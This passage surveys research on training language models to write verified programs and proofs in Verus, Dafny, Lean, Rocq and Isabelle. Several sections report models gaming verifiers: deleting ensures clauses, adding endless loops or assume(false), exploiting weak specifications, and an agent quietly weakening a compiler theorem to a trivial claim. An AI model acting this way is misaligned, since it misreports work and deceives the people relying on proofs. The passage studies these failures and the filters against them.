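The share of distinct programs that passed verification rose from 22% to 72%. The model had surely improved, though it may also have learned to write programs that were easier to prove. Duplicates also became more common, and in the second round they made up nearly four out of five programs that the model invented without a tutorial example. A new release of Verus then broke many of the verified programs, and 6.9 million remained after an automatic update.

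The developers also had to filter out cheating. Some answers deleted the keyword `ensures`, which turned the claims that the program had to prove into assumptions. Others put an endless loop before the final line, so the program never returned a result and Verus accepted any claim about it. (Verus now requires a proof that loops end.) The filter rejects any answer that changes the given specification or adds an assumption such as `assume`. The developers warn that a model trained without this filter cheats more and more. However, the filter can't detect when a specification that the model invented is too weak to be useful.

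### Where the skill came from

The generated programs are short, and the developers didn't expect them to teach a model to verify real systems. They therefore added 4,557 examples from sessions in which a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved Verus tasks. The examples include the agent's reasoning, its edits and the errors it encountered. Some of the tasks came from three real systems, so the developers left those systems out of the test.

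They used all this data to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model than Sonnet. The table shows the share of tasks Qwen proved without repair rounds after different kinds of training. VerusBench has 150 small programs, and VeruSAGE-Bench has 560 tasks from six real systems.

| Training data, early 2026 | VerusBench, 1 attempt | VerusBench, 100 attempts | VeruSAGE-Bench, 1 attempt | VeruSAGE-Bench, 100 attempts |
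|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| SAFE's data | 22% | 65% | 1% | 6% |
| 6.9 million generated programs | 57% | 79% | 3% | 15% |
| 4,557 examples from Sonnet | 18% | 47% | 9% | 35% |
| Both | 18% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, for comparison | 46% | 72% | 26% | 46% |

On small programs the loop worked very well by itself, and the small model beat Sonnet with one attempt. But on real systems, 6.9 million generated programs raised the score by only 5 points, while a few thousand examples from Sonnet raised it by 25. When the developers replaced Sonnet with OpenAI's weaker o4-mini as the teacher, the finished model scored 15%, no better than without a teacher.

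The developers also generated more programs than they needed, at 6.9 million. Scores on small programs had mostly levelled off with 5–10% of the data. On real systems, training on 0.5% of the generated programs (about 35,000) together with the Sonnet examples worked nearly as well as training on the full set.

Training on verified examples can make a model worse at tasks that the examples don't resemble. Training on SAFE's data lowered the small model's score on real systems from 10% to 6%. Adding the Sonnet examples lowered its single-attempt score on small programs from 57% to 18%, although the model recovered most of the loss with 100 attempts.

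VeruSyn's main selling point is cost. With 100 first attempts and up to 500 repairs per task, the small model proved 49% of the system tasks for $0.61 each, while Sonnet proved 54% for $39.24. This comparison overstates the saving, because few people would pay for 600 answers from Sonnet. Without repair, Sonnet proved 39% in 10 attempts, and the small model needed 100 to match it. If cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, those runs would cost about $0.80 per task for Sonnet and $0.17 for the small model. That fivefold saving is still useful, but it is much smaller than the fiftyfold saving in the paper.

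### Dafny and other languages

Banerjee and colleagues used a simpler method to collect training data for Dafny. They ran DafnyPro, their system for adding proof hints, with large Claude models and kept the attempts. They then made 31,000 training examples by pairing each failed attempt with hints that verify. One version also included plain-English explanations of the verifier's error messages. With five attempts per program, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters verified 68% of 197 DafnyBench programs held back from training, and one with 14 billion verified 70%.

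The 70% comes from combining two models. The one trained on plain hints did slightly better on the first attempt, and the one trained with error explanations did better after five attempts. Banerjee and colleagues therefore used the first model for three attempts and the second for two. The result suggests that a model must be trained on examples of repair to make good use of error messages. ATLAS, a toolkit that Baksys, Zetzsche and colleagues presented in 2025, takes VeruSyn's approach further by synthesising verified code at scale.

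In Lean, much of the progress in mathematics comes from the same kind of loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis by Max Tan at MIT, describes how DeepSeek-Prover trained on feedback from Lean's checker and how Goedel-Prover started from every verified proof in Mathlib. That gave Goedel-Prover a far larger seed set than any Verus project could collect. For TLA+, *TLA-Prover* uses the model checker's verdict as its reward. RocqStar enlarged its Rocq data without generating any new proofs.

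### The verifier as a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the verifier gives its answer a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This means nobody has to supply a correct proof for the model to copy.

The studies below all use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each task, the model writes a group of answers with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, and each answer gets an advantage:

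advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose one of eight answers passes the verifier and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. Training then makes the successful answer more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

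This is a serious problem in languages that models handle badly. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of K answers is useful, meaning it contains both successes and failures, with probability 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K. With eight answers, nearly every group is useful at p = 50%, but only about 8% are at p = 1%. The model must sometimes succeed before a reward can improve it, so a seed matters as much here as in the generate-check-retrain loop.

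Tan trained models to write Dafny programs and proofs for given specifications from the vericoding benchmark. In his first run, a program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled, and the average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% to 53.9%. Tan then read some of the answers, including two that Dafny correctly accepted because they met their specifications. One task, about packing cowbells, only required the result to be at least zero, and the model returned zero. Another, about the area of a farm, included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model just called it.

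He had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all the Dafny tasks in the benchmark and dropped those that were trivially easy or whose specifications were unfaithful or gave away the answer. That left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. A new run on these ended at 9.7%. A third run, in which the model had up to four attempts per task and saw the verifier's errors after each failure, ended at 31.1%.

| Tan's three runs, May 2026 | Model | Tasks | Measure | Start | Best | End |
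|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | programming exercises, unfiltered | average reward, 1 attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered | 7 billion parameters | filtered tasks from the whole benchmark | average reward, 1 attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| With error messages | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | filtered tasks from the whole benchmark | share verified within 4 attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

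These runs differ in too many ways to show that loopholes produced most of the 53.9%, or that error messages recovered half of the score lost after filtering. The filter removed easy tasks as well as flawed ones, and the second run drew on more varied sources. That run's score also peaked at 24.7% before collapsing, so the fall to 9.7% partly reflects unstable training.

The extra attempts didn't produce the recovery either. Of the 320 held-out attempts that Tan logged, 90 ended in a verified program, and 87 of those had verified on the first try. After a failure, the model often submitted an almost empty answer. The third run also used a much larger model and a different reward, and Tan says that it can't isolate the effect of the error messages. The runs do establish that a model will find the weak specifications in its training tasks, and that removing them makes training much harder.

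### Rewarding strong specifications and partial proofs

*Re:Form* deals with a version of the same problem in which the model writes the specification. Its training set consists of 20,000 Dafny functions, mostly translated from Python, with specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a function, the model must write a specification that the function meets. When the reward depended only on whether Dafny could verify the result, the model learned to leave out anything difficult. More and more specifications verified, but they became steadily weaker.

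The solution was an extra reward for specifications at least as strong as Claude's. Dafny checks two implications:

- Claude's precondition ⇒ the model's precondition
- Claude's precondition ⇒ (the model's postcondition ⇒ Claude's postcondition)

The first implication stops the model from excluding difficult inputs, and the second stops it from guaranteeing less about the result. For the `Max` method from earlier, Claude's specification might have both `ensures` lines, while the model writes only the first, which requires the result to be at least as large as each input. The second implication then fails, because a result of |a| + |b| would satisfy the model's specification but not Claude's. The model therefore doesn't get the extra reward.

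This stopped the decline in the specifications' strength, though slightly fewer of them verified. On 300 harder programs, each built by chaining several functions together, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's verification rate from 8.3% to 14.0%, with one attempt per program. Claude, which had written the training data, scored 2.7%. Some of the trained model's specifications also contained correct and useful conditions that Claude's lacked. Still, the model is rewarded only for matching Claude, and both describe what the code does, so if the code has a bug, a strong specification may faithfully describe it.

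Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, tackled the shortage of successes with a reward that gives partial credit for each part of a proof that works. Before training, they count what each task requires the verifier to prove in five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. They then calculate the share proved in each category that occurs in the task and take a weighted average of these shares. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25.

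Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety conditions, and a program fails one postcondition. It scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. A reward for full verification alone would give it nothing. Because the counts are fixed, the model can't gain by adding trivial invariants of its own. Penalties and a bonus of 2 for complete proofs then put the answers in this order:

- a complete proof of the original specification scores 2 to 3
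- an honest partial proof scores 0 to 1
- a program with an altered specification scores −1 to 0, even if it verifies
- submitting nothing scores −1.5
- a proof that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less

The model works as an agent and can run Dafny, read the errors and revise for up to 20 turns. A second model, trained only to write proof hints and then frozen, adds its own hints to each submission. The better of the original and hinted versions counts.

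| DafnyBench tasks held back from training, October 2026, 35-billion-parameter model | Writing proof hints only | Writing code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned on finished proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The last two rows give the most useful comparison because only the reward differed. Partial credit made little difference when the model wrote only hints, but it added 22.5 points when the model also had to write the code. The absolute scores are somewhat too high because Ma and colleagues reported the saved version of each model that did best on the held-out tasks. As with VeruSyn, training the model to copy finished proofs made it worse at a different task, in this case repairing proofs over many turns.

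It's odd that the trained model did so much better when it had to write the code as well. The frozen helper explains 4.8 points of the difference. The rest may arise because a model that writes its own code can choose an algorithm that is easy to prove. It can also exploit a weak specification, as Tan's model did. Ma and colleagues check that the specification comes back unchanged, but this doesn't show that it was strong enough. Without a check of the finished programs, nobody can say how much of the 93.5% comes from programs that do what was intended.

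### What checking costs in each language

All these methods call the verifier many times. Tan's first run alone called Dafny about 200,000 times, and VeruSyn had 14.7 million distinct programs to check. A slow verifier could therefore make these methods impractical for a language.

*ITPEval* timed the four proof assistants on the same 16 files. Starting Isabelle afresh each time took 472 seconds in total, and HOL Light took 527. The benchmark's developers then kept each system running between files while making sure that nothing carried over from one file to the next. Isabelle's time fell to 6.9 seconds and HOL Light's to 149. At these faster rates, 200,000 checks on one such setup would take:

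| Proof assistant, kept running | Time for 16 files | Estimated time for 200,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq | 0.5 seconds | 2 hours |
| Lean | 3.7 seconds | 13 hours |
| Isabelle | 6.9 seconds | 1 day |
| HOL Light | 149 seconds | 3 weeks |

These estimates are low because the files contained only statements, and proofs take longer to check. But they show that most of Isabelle's apparent slowness was start-up time. Without the improvement, the same 200,000 checks would take more than two months.

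Memory can be a harder limit. *ProofWala* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025) tried many proof steps in parallel by copying the state of the proof assistant, which worked in Lean and Rocq. In Isabelle, each copy needed a full installation and tens of gigabytes, so the researchers gave up on large parallel searches there. This limit matters most for methods that explore a proof step by step. A loop that generates whole files can use a few running copies of Isabelle, as *ITPEval* did. Researchers have also trained a prover for the Isabelle proofs of seL4, an operating-system kernel.

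### Which languages benefit

For small models, training on verifier-checked examples has made up for much of the shortage of Verus code. Verus has only eight open-source verified systems, but it now has a training set that lets a small model compete with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least when the small model can make many attempts. In this sense, the method narrows the gap between languages with large libraries and those without.

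But VeruSyn needed much more than a verifier. It started from SAFE's data, and Verus experts wrote hundreds of programs for it. Fine-tuning took about two days on 32 high-end GPUs. Above all, it needed a stronger model that could already write proofs for real Verus tasks. The failure of o4-mini as a teacher suggests that this kind of training would help much less with a language that no model handles well.

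The choice of language also depends on who sponsors the work. VeruSyn came out of Microsoft Research. Two of DafnyPro's three authors work at Amazon Web Services and also contributed to ATLAS, and most of Ma's co-authors work there too. Together, these projects cover Verus, Dafny and Nagini. Training in one language may also widen its lead over others. On a set of simple functions that Ma and colleagues kept out of training, their Dafny-trained model improved from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny and from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus. The gap between the two languages grew from 51 points to 56, even though the Verus score more than doubled.

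The largest models depend less on this kind of training. It raised the score of Ma and colleagues' model from 56.3% to 100% on Nagini tasks based on real changes to Python projects, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.3% in the same 20-turn loop without it. So the main benefit of this training at present is cheaper proofs in languages that the best models can already write. The lack of a sponsor is a bigger obstacle to this than a slow verifier, because engineers can often speed up the verifier if somebody pays them to do it.

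## Carrying skill from one formal language to another

Training on verifier-checked examples requires a seed set, a capable teacher and a sponsor, and many formal languages lack at least one of these. These languages could still benefit if skill in one language carried over to another, which researchers call transfer. Training on Lean would then improve a model's Rocq, and the money Amazon spends on Dafny would help people who use Verus. In negative transfer, training on one language makes a model worse at another.

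Developers can try to transfer skill between formal languages in three ways: train one model on several languages together, translate programs or proofs from a language with more text into one with less, or have the model write in an easier language and convert the result. All three have produced gains, but most of those gains have a simpler explanation than transfer.

### Training one model on two proof assistants

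Joint training goes back to Jiang, Li and Jamnik's *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe 332,000 formal statements in English, about 244,000 from Isabelle's archive and 88,000 from Lean's Mathlib. They then trained three versions of LLaMA 33B, an early open-weight model, to write the formal statement from the English. One trained on both languages, one on Isabelle alone and one on Lean alone, all for the same number of steps.

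Two experts rated the results on 100 problems without knowing which model had written each one. They judged 16% of the joint model's Isabelle statements and 18% of its Lean statements acceptable with at most minor corrections, compared with 6% to 11% for the single-language models and 0% for the original LLaMA. With only 100 problems, the gap between 16% and 11% could easily be chance, but the gap between 18% and 6% probably isn't.

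The joint model's Isabelle output also compiled less often than the Isabelle-only model's, at 24% against 36% on competition problems and 18% against 30% on university exercises. Part of this apparent negative transfer may arise because Isabelle accepts statements whose variables have no stated type, and Jiang and colleagues saw the Isabelle-only model write many of these.

Thakur and colleagues extended the idea from statements to proofs in ProofWala, whose 2026 version compares joint and separate training on Lean and Rocq. Each of its roughly 450,000 data points records a proof state, the tactic applied to it and the resulting state. The Lean data comes from Mathlib, and the Rocq data comes from CompCert (a verified C compiler), MathComp (mostly algebra) and GeoCoq (geometry). Both languages use the same prompt format, which doesn't name the proof assistant.

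The researchers trained three copies of CodeT5-Base, a model with only 220 million parameters: one on Lean, one on Rocq and one on both. Each model suggested tactics to a search program, which had ten minutes per theorem (twenty for GeoCoq). For a fifth test, they trained the Rocq model and the joint model further on a small Rocq library of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics.

| Theorems proved within five attempts | Number of theorems | Trained on one language | Trained on Lean and Rocq | p-value |
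|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | 991 | 28.3% | 30.6% | 0.018 |
| MathComp (Rocq) | 536 | 30.2% | 30.5% | 0.355 |
| GeoCoq (Rocq) | 505 | 34.5% | 35.8% | 0.135 |
| CompCert (Rocq) | 501 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 0.191 |
| Category theory (Rocq), after further training | 101 | 45.5% | 53.5% | 0.008 |

The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a lead this large if joint training made no difference. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only the gains on Mathlib and category theory are significant. After a standard correction for running five tests, only the category theory gain would be significant. The joint model was slightly behind on MathComp and GeoCoq when given a single attempt.

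CompCert is the only software in the table, so it is the most relevant test for assurance. The joint model proved about six more of the 501 CompCert theorems, which could well be due to chance.

### What the joint models may have learned

The category theory result is the strongest. Thakur and colleagues found that many of the theorems that only the joint model could prove had close counterparts in its Lean training data, such as the theorem that identity maps are monic (a general form of being one-to-one). The Rocq-only model had trained on a compiler, algebra and geometry, so it had presumably seen very little category theory before the final round of training.

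This shows that a model can usefully learn a piece of mathematics in Lean and apply it in Rocq, but it doesn't show that general skill at proving theorems carried over. A verification project mostly defines its own terms, so its theorems will rarely have counterparts in another language's library.

Repetition may explain some of the rest. All three ProofWala models trained for the same number of steps, so the Lean-only model went through its examples about 18 times and the joint model about 10 times. The difference was larger in the 2023 study, where the Lean-only model went through the Lean data about 13 times and the joint model about 3 times. About halfway through that training, the single-language models began to get worse at predicting text they hadn't seen, a typical sign of memorising. The joint models may therefore have done better partly because their data was more varied. Neither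 study tested this by replacing the second proof language with the same amount of other text, such as Python.

A different kind of experiment suggests that a general habit of reasoning is part of what carries over. In *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, Kirtania and Iyer (2025) compared a model's internal activity on Lean proof steps with and without an explanation in ordinary language. They then added the average difference to the model's activity while it proved new theorems, which made it more likely to explain its steps. This raised scores in Lean, and they report gains on Rocq problems too, though the added difference represents informal reasoning, which isn't specific to Lean.

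### Translating Dafny programs into Verus

AlphaVerus uses Dafny's larger stock of programs to produce examples in Verus. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, started with 562 Dafny programs from DafnyBench, a description of Verus syntax and five example translations. They used Llama 3.1 70B without any fine-tuning. What the system learns takes the form of examples, which it puts into later prompts. Each round has three stages:

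1. **Translation.** The model writes up to 256 Verus versions of a Dafny program, and Verus checks them. If none verifies, the versions with valid syntax go on to repair.
2. **Repair.** The model sees the verifier's errors and writes several revisions of each faulty program, then revisions of those, up to eight levels deep. The search spends more attempts on the more promising versions.
3. **Filtering.** Fixed rules reject cheats such as `assume(false)`. A model compares each translation with its Dafny source. Another model tries to satisfy the new specification with something trivial, such as an empty array, and if Verus accepts that, the system discards the translation.

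To decide which versions are promising, the repair stage uses the verifier's report:

score = (verified functions − a × errors − b × warnings) / all functions

Here a and b are fixed penalties. Suppose a is 0.5 and a program has three functions. If two verify and one causes an error, the program scores (2 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.5. If only one verifies and two cause errors, it scores 0. The search can therefore use the score to distinguish a near miss from a worse failure, although Verus rejects both.

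The filtering stage was essential. When the researchers removed it, the model used `assume(false)` in one program, the system reused that program as an example, and soon nearly every translation contained the same trick.

With the filter, the system translated 247 programs, or about 45%. A correct Dafny proof often isn't enough for Verus, which requires more. Aggarwal and colleagues then tested whether the translated examples helped models write verified code from a specification. On 85 functions based on HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, Llama had solved 10 with 256 attempts each. It solved 23 with the translated examples in its prompt, and the repair search raised that to 28. The repair search used extra attempts, but more fresh samples had stopped helping by then. The examples Llama produced also raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 23 to 32.

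The gain on a second test set, based on another collection of Python exercises called MBPP, was even larger, from 26.9% to 65.7%. This result is less reliable because some of the test programs come from the Dafny collection in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024), and AlphaVerus may have translated similar programs.

These results show that a few hundred verified Verus programs help a model write Verus. They don't show that the programs had to come from Dafny. VeruSyn later produced millions of Verus programs without translating any. For a language with almost no public code, though, translation gives a model something to start from, and every accepted program becomes permanent training text in the new language. (A later section covers a much larger translation, of a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean.)

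### A simpler proof language for Isabelle

There is plenty of Isabelle text, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *IsaMini* that its usual proof language, Isar, is badly suited to models. Isar imitates the way mathematicians write, so a proof can refer to an earlier fact as `this`, or pass it on without naming it by using a word such as `hence`. Some words that mean nearly the same in English also have different effects in Isar. For example, `moreover` collects facts for later use, while `also` chains them together, as in deriving a ≤ c from a ≤ b and b ≤ c.

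Xu and colleagues designed a replacement called MiniLang with 16 commands, where Isar has more than 29. Suppose H is the fact that 12 divides n. Here are two steps of a proof in both languages:

```
have "6 dvd n" using H by presburger      (* Isar *)
hence "2 dvd n" by presburger

HAVE A: "6 dvd n" END WITH H              (* MiniLang *)
HAVE B: "2 dvd n" END WITH A
```

In Isar, the proof's author picks a proof method, such as `presburger` for arithmetic, and `hence` refers to the previous line without naming it. In MiniLang, every fact has a name, and `END` calls Isabelle's automation to find the proof. The names after `WITH` are only suggestions, so MiniLang ignores any lemma a model invents. Invented lemmas are one of the most common causes of failure in Lean. Isabelle's kernel still checks everything, so MiniLang adds no new way to prove something false.

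Nobody had ever written a proof in MiniLang, so the researchers built a rule-based translator with more than 20 stages. It converted about 85% of the proofs in Isabelle's archive, producing some 285,000 MiniLang proofs, more than most established languages have. Proofs with many intermediate steps were more likely to fail, so the new collection over-represents easy ones.

The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each language. The table gives the results for the stronger model, based on DeepSeek-Prover, on 2,962 goals from the archive.

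| Goals proved in one attempt | With improved automation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLang | 69.1% | 35.5% |
| Isar | 63.9% | 40.2% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of 29 percentage points, from 40.2% with ordinary Isar to 69.1% with MiniLang. But adding the same automation to Isar raised its score to 63.9%, so the new language accounts for only about 5 of those points. Without the automation, MiniLang scored about 5 points lower than Isar, mostly because it required the model to close each remaining goal separately, and the model miscounted the goals.

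DeepSeek-Prover had probably seen the test proofs during its original training. Those proofs were in Isar, so this would have favoured Isar and made the simpler notation's 5-point advantage look smaller than it is. The other model, whose makers had removed the test proofs from its training data, showed almost the same pattern. A simpler notation therefore seems to help, but stronger automation helps far more.

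### Dafny as an intermediate language for ordinary code

Verification tools already rely heavily on conversion. Dafny's verifier first translates a program into Boogie, an intermediate verification language, and then generates queries for an SMT solver from the Boogie program. Nagini does the same for Python through another intermediate language, Viper. Someone who wants to verify programs in a new language therefore only has to write a translator into Boogie or Viper, not a new prover. However, the translator becomes part of the trusted base, because if it mistranslates a program, a proof about the translation may not hold for the original.

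Some researchers now use Dafny itself in this role, with a language model doing part of the work. They have tried both directions, and how much assurance the proof provides depends on the direction.

Dafny's compiler can translate verified programs into Python, Java, C#, JavaScript or Go. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* notes that Amazon has used this in production, writing authorization and encryption logic for its cloud service in Dafny and deploying the generated Java.

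*Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* describes a chatbot that hides this process from the user. The user asks for a Python function in English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a specification in Dafny, explains it in English and revises it until the user agrees. It then writes a verified program, which the Dafny compiler turns into Python. The resulting code passed all the tests on 77% of 164 HumanEval tasks, compared with 86% when Claude wrote Python directly.

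The paper estimates that falling back on ordinary Python whenever Dafny failed would raise the total to about 88%. That estimate appears to apply Claude's usual success rate to the tasks where Dafny failed, although these are probably harder than average. The benefit was therefore small at best. Many of the failures had nothing to do with proofs. For example, Dafny sequences can't mix numbers and text as Python lists can, so the compiled code returned special objects that the tests didn't recognise.

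One demonstration shows how the specification can go wrong. The user asked for a sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous three, but mistyped the last index as n−4. The definition then referred to a term before the start of the sequence, so Dafny would have rejected it. Claude invented an extra starting value to make it verify. The user caught this only by reading the English summary.

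**From Python to Dafny.** In the other direction, the Python program already exists, and a model has to translate it into Dafny before anyone can verify it. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested this on 103 correct and 103 buggy Python programs, with a median length of seven lines. An agent that handled the whole task at once "proved" 98% of both the correct and the buggy programs. The Dafny proofs were valid, but the Dafny programs evidently no longer behaved like the Python originals.

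Lahiri prevented much of this by splitting the work into stages and hiding the property to be proved from the agent during translation. The agent also had to back up any claim of a bug by giving a specific input and proving in Dafny that the program fails on it. The system gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs and was right on 92% of those. A model that judged each program without any proof gave a verdict on all 206 and was right on 72%. This model got more programs right (about 148 against 118), but it also got more wrong (about 58 against 10).

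Most of the remaining errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program has to handle. An error rate of 8% is far too high for assurance, and with a model, unlike a compiler, there is no reason to expect the same accuracy on the next program. The perfect VeriContest score also depends on a translator, from Rust to Lean, but that translator is a single tool that people can inspect and test, and it treats every program the same way.

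### When one language interferes with another

Negative transfer is well known in ordinary language models. When developers train a model on many human languages, it can do worse on the ones with little text because the others crowd them out. Thakur and colleagues point out that their joint models didn't get worse in this way, and suggest that proof assistants have more in common with one another than human languages do.

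There is evidence of interference elsewhere, though. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) tested models on competition mathematics in Dafny and found that they often confused Dafny with a proof assistant. They also couldn't predict which steps the solver would prove without help, which is most of the skill in writing Dafny. Habits from mainstream programming languages may have hurt the code-specialised models that failed at TLA+. Ma and colleagues record a case where a proof-hint generator trained on one language was given a program in another and returned output the verifier couldn't parse.

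Most of these are syntax errors, which a verifier reports immediately and current models can usually fix. Missing library knowledge is harder to fix, as the gap between self-contained and library files in *ITPEval* suggests. Searching the target library can help, as can a design that tolerates wrong names, like MiniLang's.

### Transfer in current models

The joint-training experiments used small or old models, so their results may not apply to current ones. CodeT5-Base has less than a hundredth of the parameters of LLaMA 33B, which dates from 2023. The leading models have already trained on public text in all of these languages, so nobody can observe what happens when they are first trained on a second one.

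In the closest test on a recent model, described in the previous section, Ma and colleagues trained a model on Dafny and tested it on Verus. Its success at writing code with proofs rose from about 16 to 34 of 93 functions, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers call this strong evidence that the skills generalise.

The model's Verus syntax got worse during this task, and the share of its turns that the system couldn't interpret rose from 51% to 70%. It still succeeded more often because its correctly formed answers were much better.

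On the task of adding proof hints to finished code, by contrast, the share of unusable turns fell from 56% to 33%, but the model solved only about 11 of 84 programs, compared with 8 before. That gain could easily be due to chance. This task tests proof skill more directly, because the model can't choose an algorithm that is easy to prove. The Dafny training may have done more to teach the model to keep working with a verifier and to write code that is easy to verify than to find proofs in Verus.

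No published experiment seems to have isolated transfer between formal languages in a current model. To do so, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same amount of Verus text, add Dafny for one copy and an equal amount of ordinary code for another, and remove test problems that have a counterpart in the Dafny data. If the copy trained on Dafny still did better on Verus, the extra skill would have to come from Dafny itself.

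## Proofs for real systems in Rocq and Isabelle

*ITPEval* gave models one attempt and no tools when it compared Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. Proof engineers now give a strong model access to a whole repository and let it run the prover and revise its proofs for hours. Under these conditions, agents have proved results about a compiler and about concurrent programs, and most of the gaps between proof assistants have shrunk or disappeared.

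Some of the evidence consists of case reports, in which a team describes one project. A case report can show that something is possible and roughly what resources it took, but not how often such projects succeed, because teams choose projects they expect to work and rarely write up failures. Other studies run an agent on every lemma in a library and report a success rate, but that rate applies to lemmas that people had already stated, put in a workable order and, in most cases, proved.

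### A compiler proof in four days

CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language to C and WebAssembly. One of its steps gives every intermediate result a name, so that `f (g x)` becomes:

```
let y = g x in
let r = f y in
r
```

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent in February 2026, proved that a step in a verified compiler preserves the meaning of every program. The proof is 7,783 lines of Rocq and took about 96 hours. Human experts had spent several months on a 5,294-line proof for a closely related step.

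The 96 hours are calendar time, measured from the project's commits. Paraskevopoulou supervised the agent between other work and kept no log of hours, so nobody knows how much expert time the proof took.

The agent needed the older proof as a template. Paraskevopoulou first asked it to finish a 1,200-line attempt that was months old, but it kept repeating itself without making progress. It made progress after Paraskevopoulou started over and told it to follow the structure of the finished proof. The agent then worked unattended for hours at a time, but its first version of the main theorem was too narrow to use inside the theorem's own proof, and Paraskevopoulou had to point this out. Near the end, Paraskevopoulou also corrected two tactics by hand.

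The most worrying episode concerned programs that never stop. The older proof handles these by counting steps: if the source program is still running after some number of steps, the compiled program must still be running after at least as many. This fails for the new compilation step because compiled programs can take fewer steps than their sources. For example, applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source and only two after compilation. The agent discovered this and produced a counterexample, but it also removed the lower bound from the theorem and filled in zero for the number of steps. Any program is unfinished after zero steps, so the weakened claim was trivially true, and Rocq accepted it. Paraskevopoulou noticed only when the final theorem needed the missing bound. The finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

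### Every lemma in an expert-grade library

Iris is a Rocq library for proving concurrent programs correct. It is based on separation logic, which lets users reason about separate regions of memory independently. Iris proofs are hard because they must cover every way threads can interleave, and a single lemma can take an expert days.

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones. The agent had no internet access and couldn't look up the old proofs in the project's history. After each attempt, a surrounding program checked the file and returned the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent could retry up to 30 times in the same session. The program also stopped any tactic that ran for more than five minutes and rejected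 placeholders, new axioms, new imports and altered statements.

The agent proved every lemma, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. The hardest needed 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or just over five minutes per lemma. The agent also proved all 217 lemmas in an Iris-based verification of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier provers had proved only about one in eight.

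Memorisation could explain some of this. Iris has been public for years, so the original proofs were probably in the model's training data. Kan and colleagues reply that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the new proofs differ from the originals. That rules out copying, but a model can still reproduce the idea of a proof, or the choice of lemma, from its training data and write the proof differently.

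The result also does not mean that an agent could have built Iris. The library's developers had already done much of the intellectual work of a verification project by choosing the definitions and breaking the theory into thousands of lemmas, each provable from the ones before.

Kan and colleagues also ran the agent on part of an unfinished Lean version of Iris, which allows an unusually close comparison between two languages:

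| The same three parts of Iris, Claude Opus 4.7 | Rocq | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas | 49 | 72 |
| Proved | 49 | 72 |
| Proved on the first attempt | 75.5% | 90.3% |
| Model time per lemma | 149 seconds | 97 seconds |

Lean looks easier in the last two rows because its version splits the theory into more and smaller lemmas. Multiplying the time per lemma by the number of lemmas gives about two hours in either language. The Rocq proofs already existed but the Lean ones did not, so the agent may have reused arguments it remembered from Rocq. Lean did not do worse than Rocq here, although it came last in *ITPEval*'s statement translations.

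A weaker model does worse on long proofs. Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 both proved every lemma in a set of 40 with short proofs, but Kimi took about seven times as long. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often failed on proofs of more than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Opus wrote proofs of over 200 lines.

### The same competition in Rocq and Lean

The 2025 problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, were new to the models, so they give a cleaner comparison than Iris does. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems in Rocq. They cite an agent from Project Numina, also running Claude, that solved all 12 in Lean.

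A difference of two problems in 12 could easily be due to chance, and the two agents had different tools and budgets. The Rocq agent used 17.7 hours of active computing time and about $1,760 worth of tokens, and launched 141 subagents. It used more than 40% of the tokens on the two problems it never solved.

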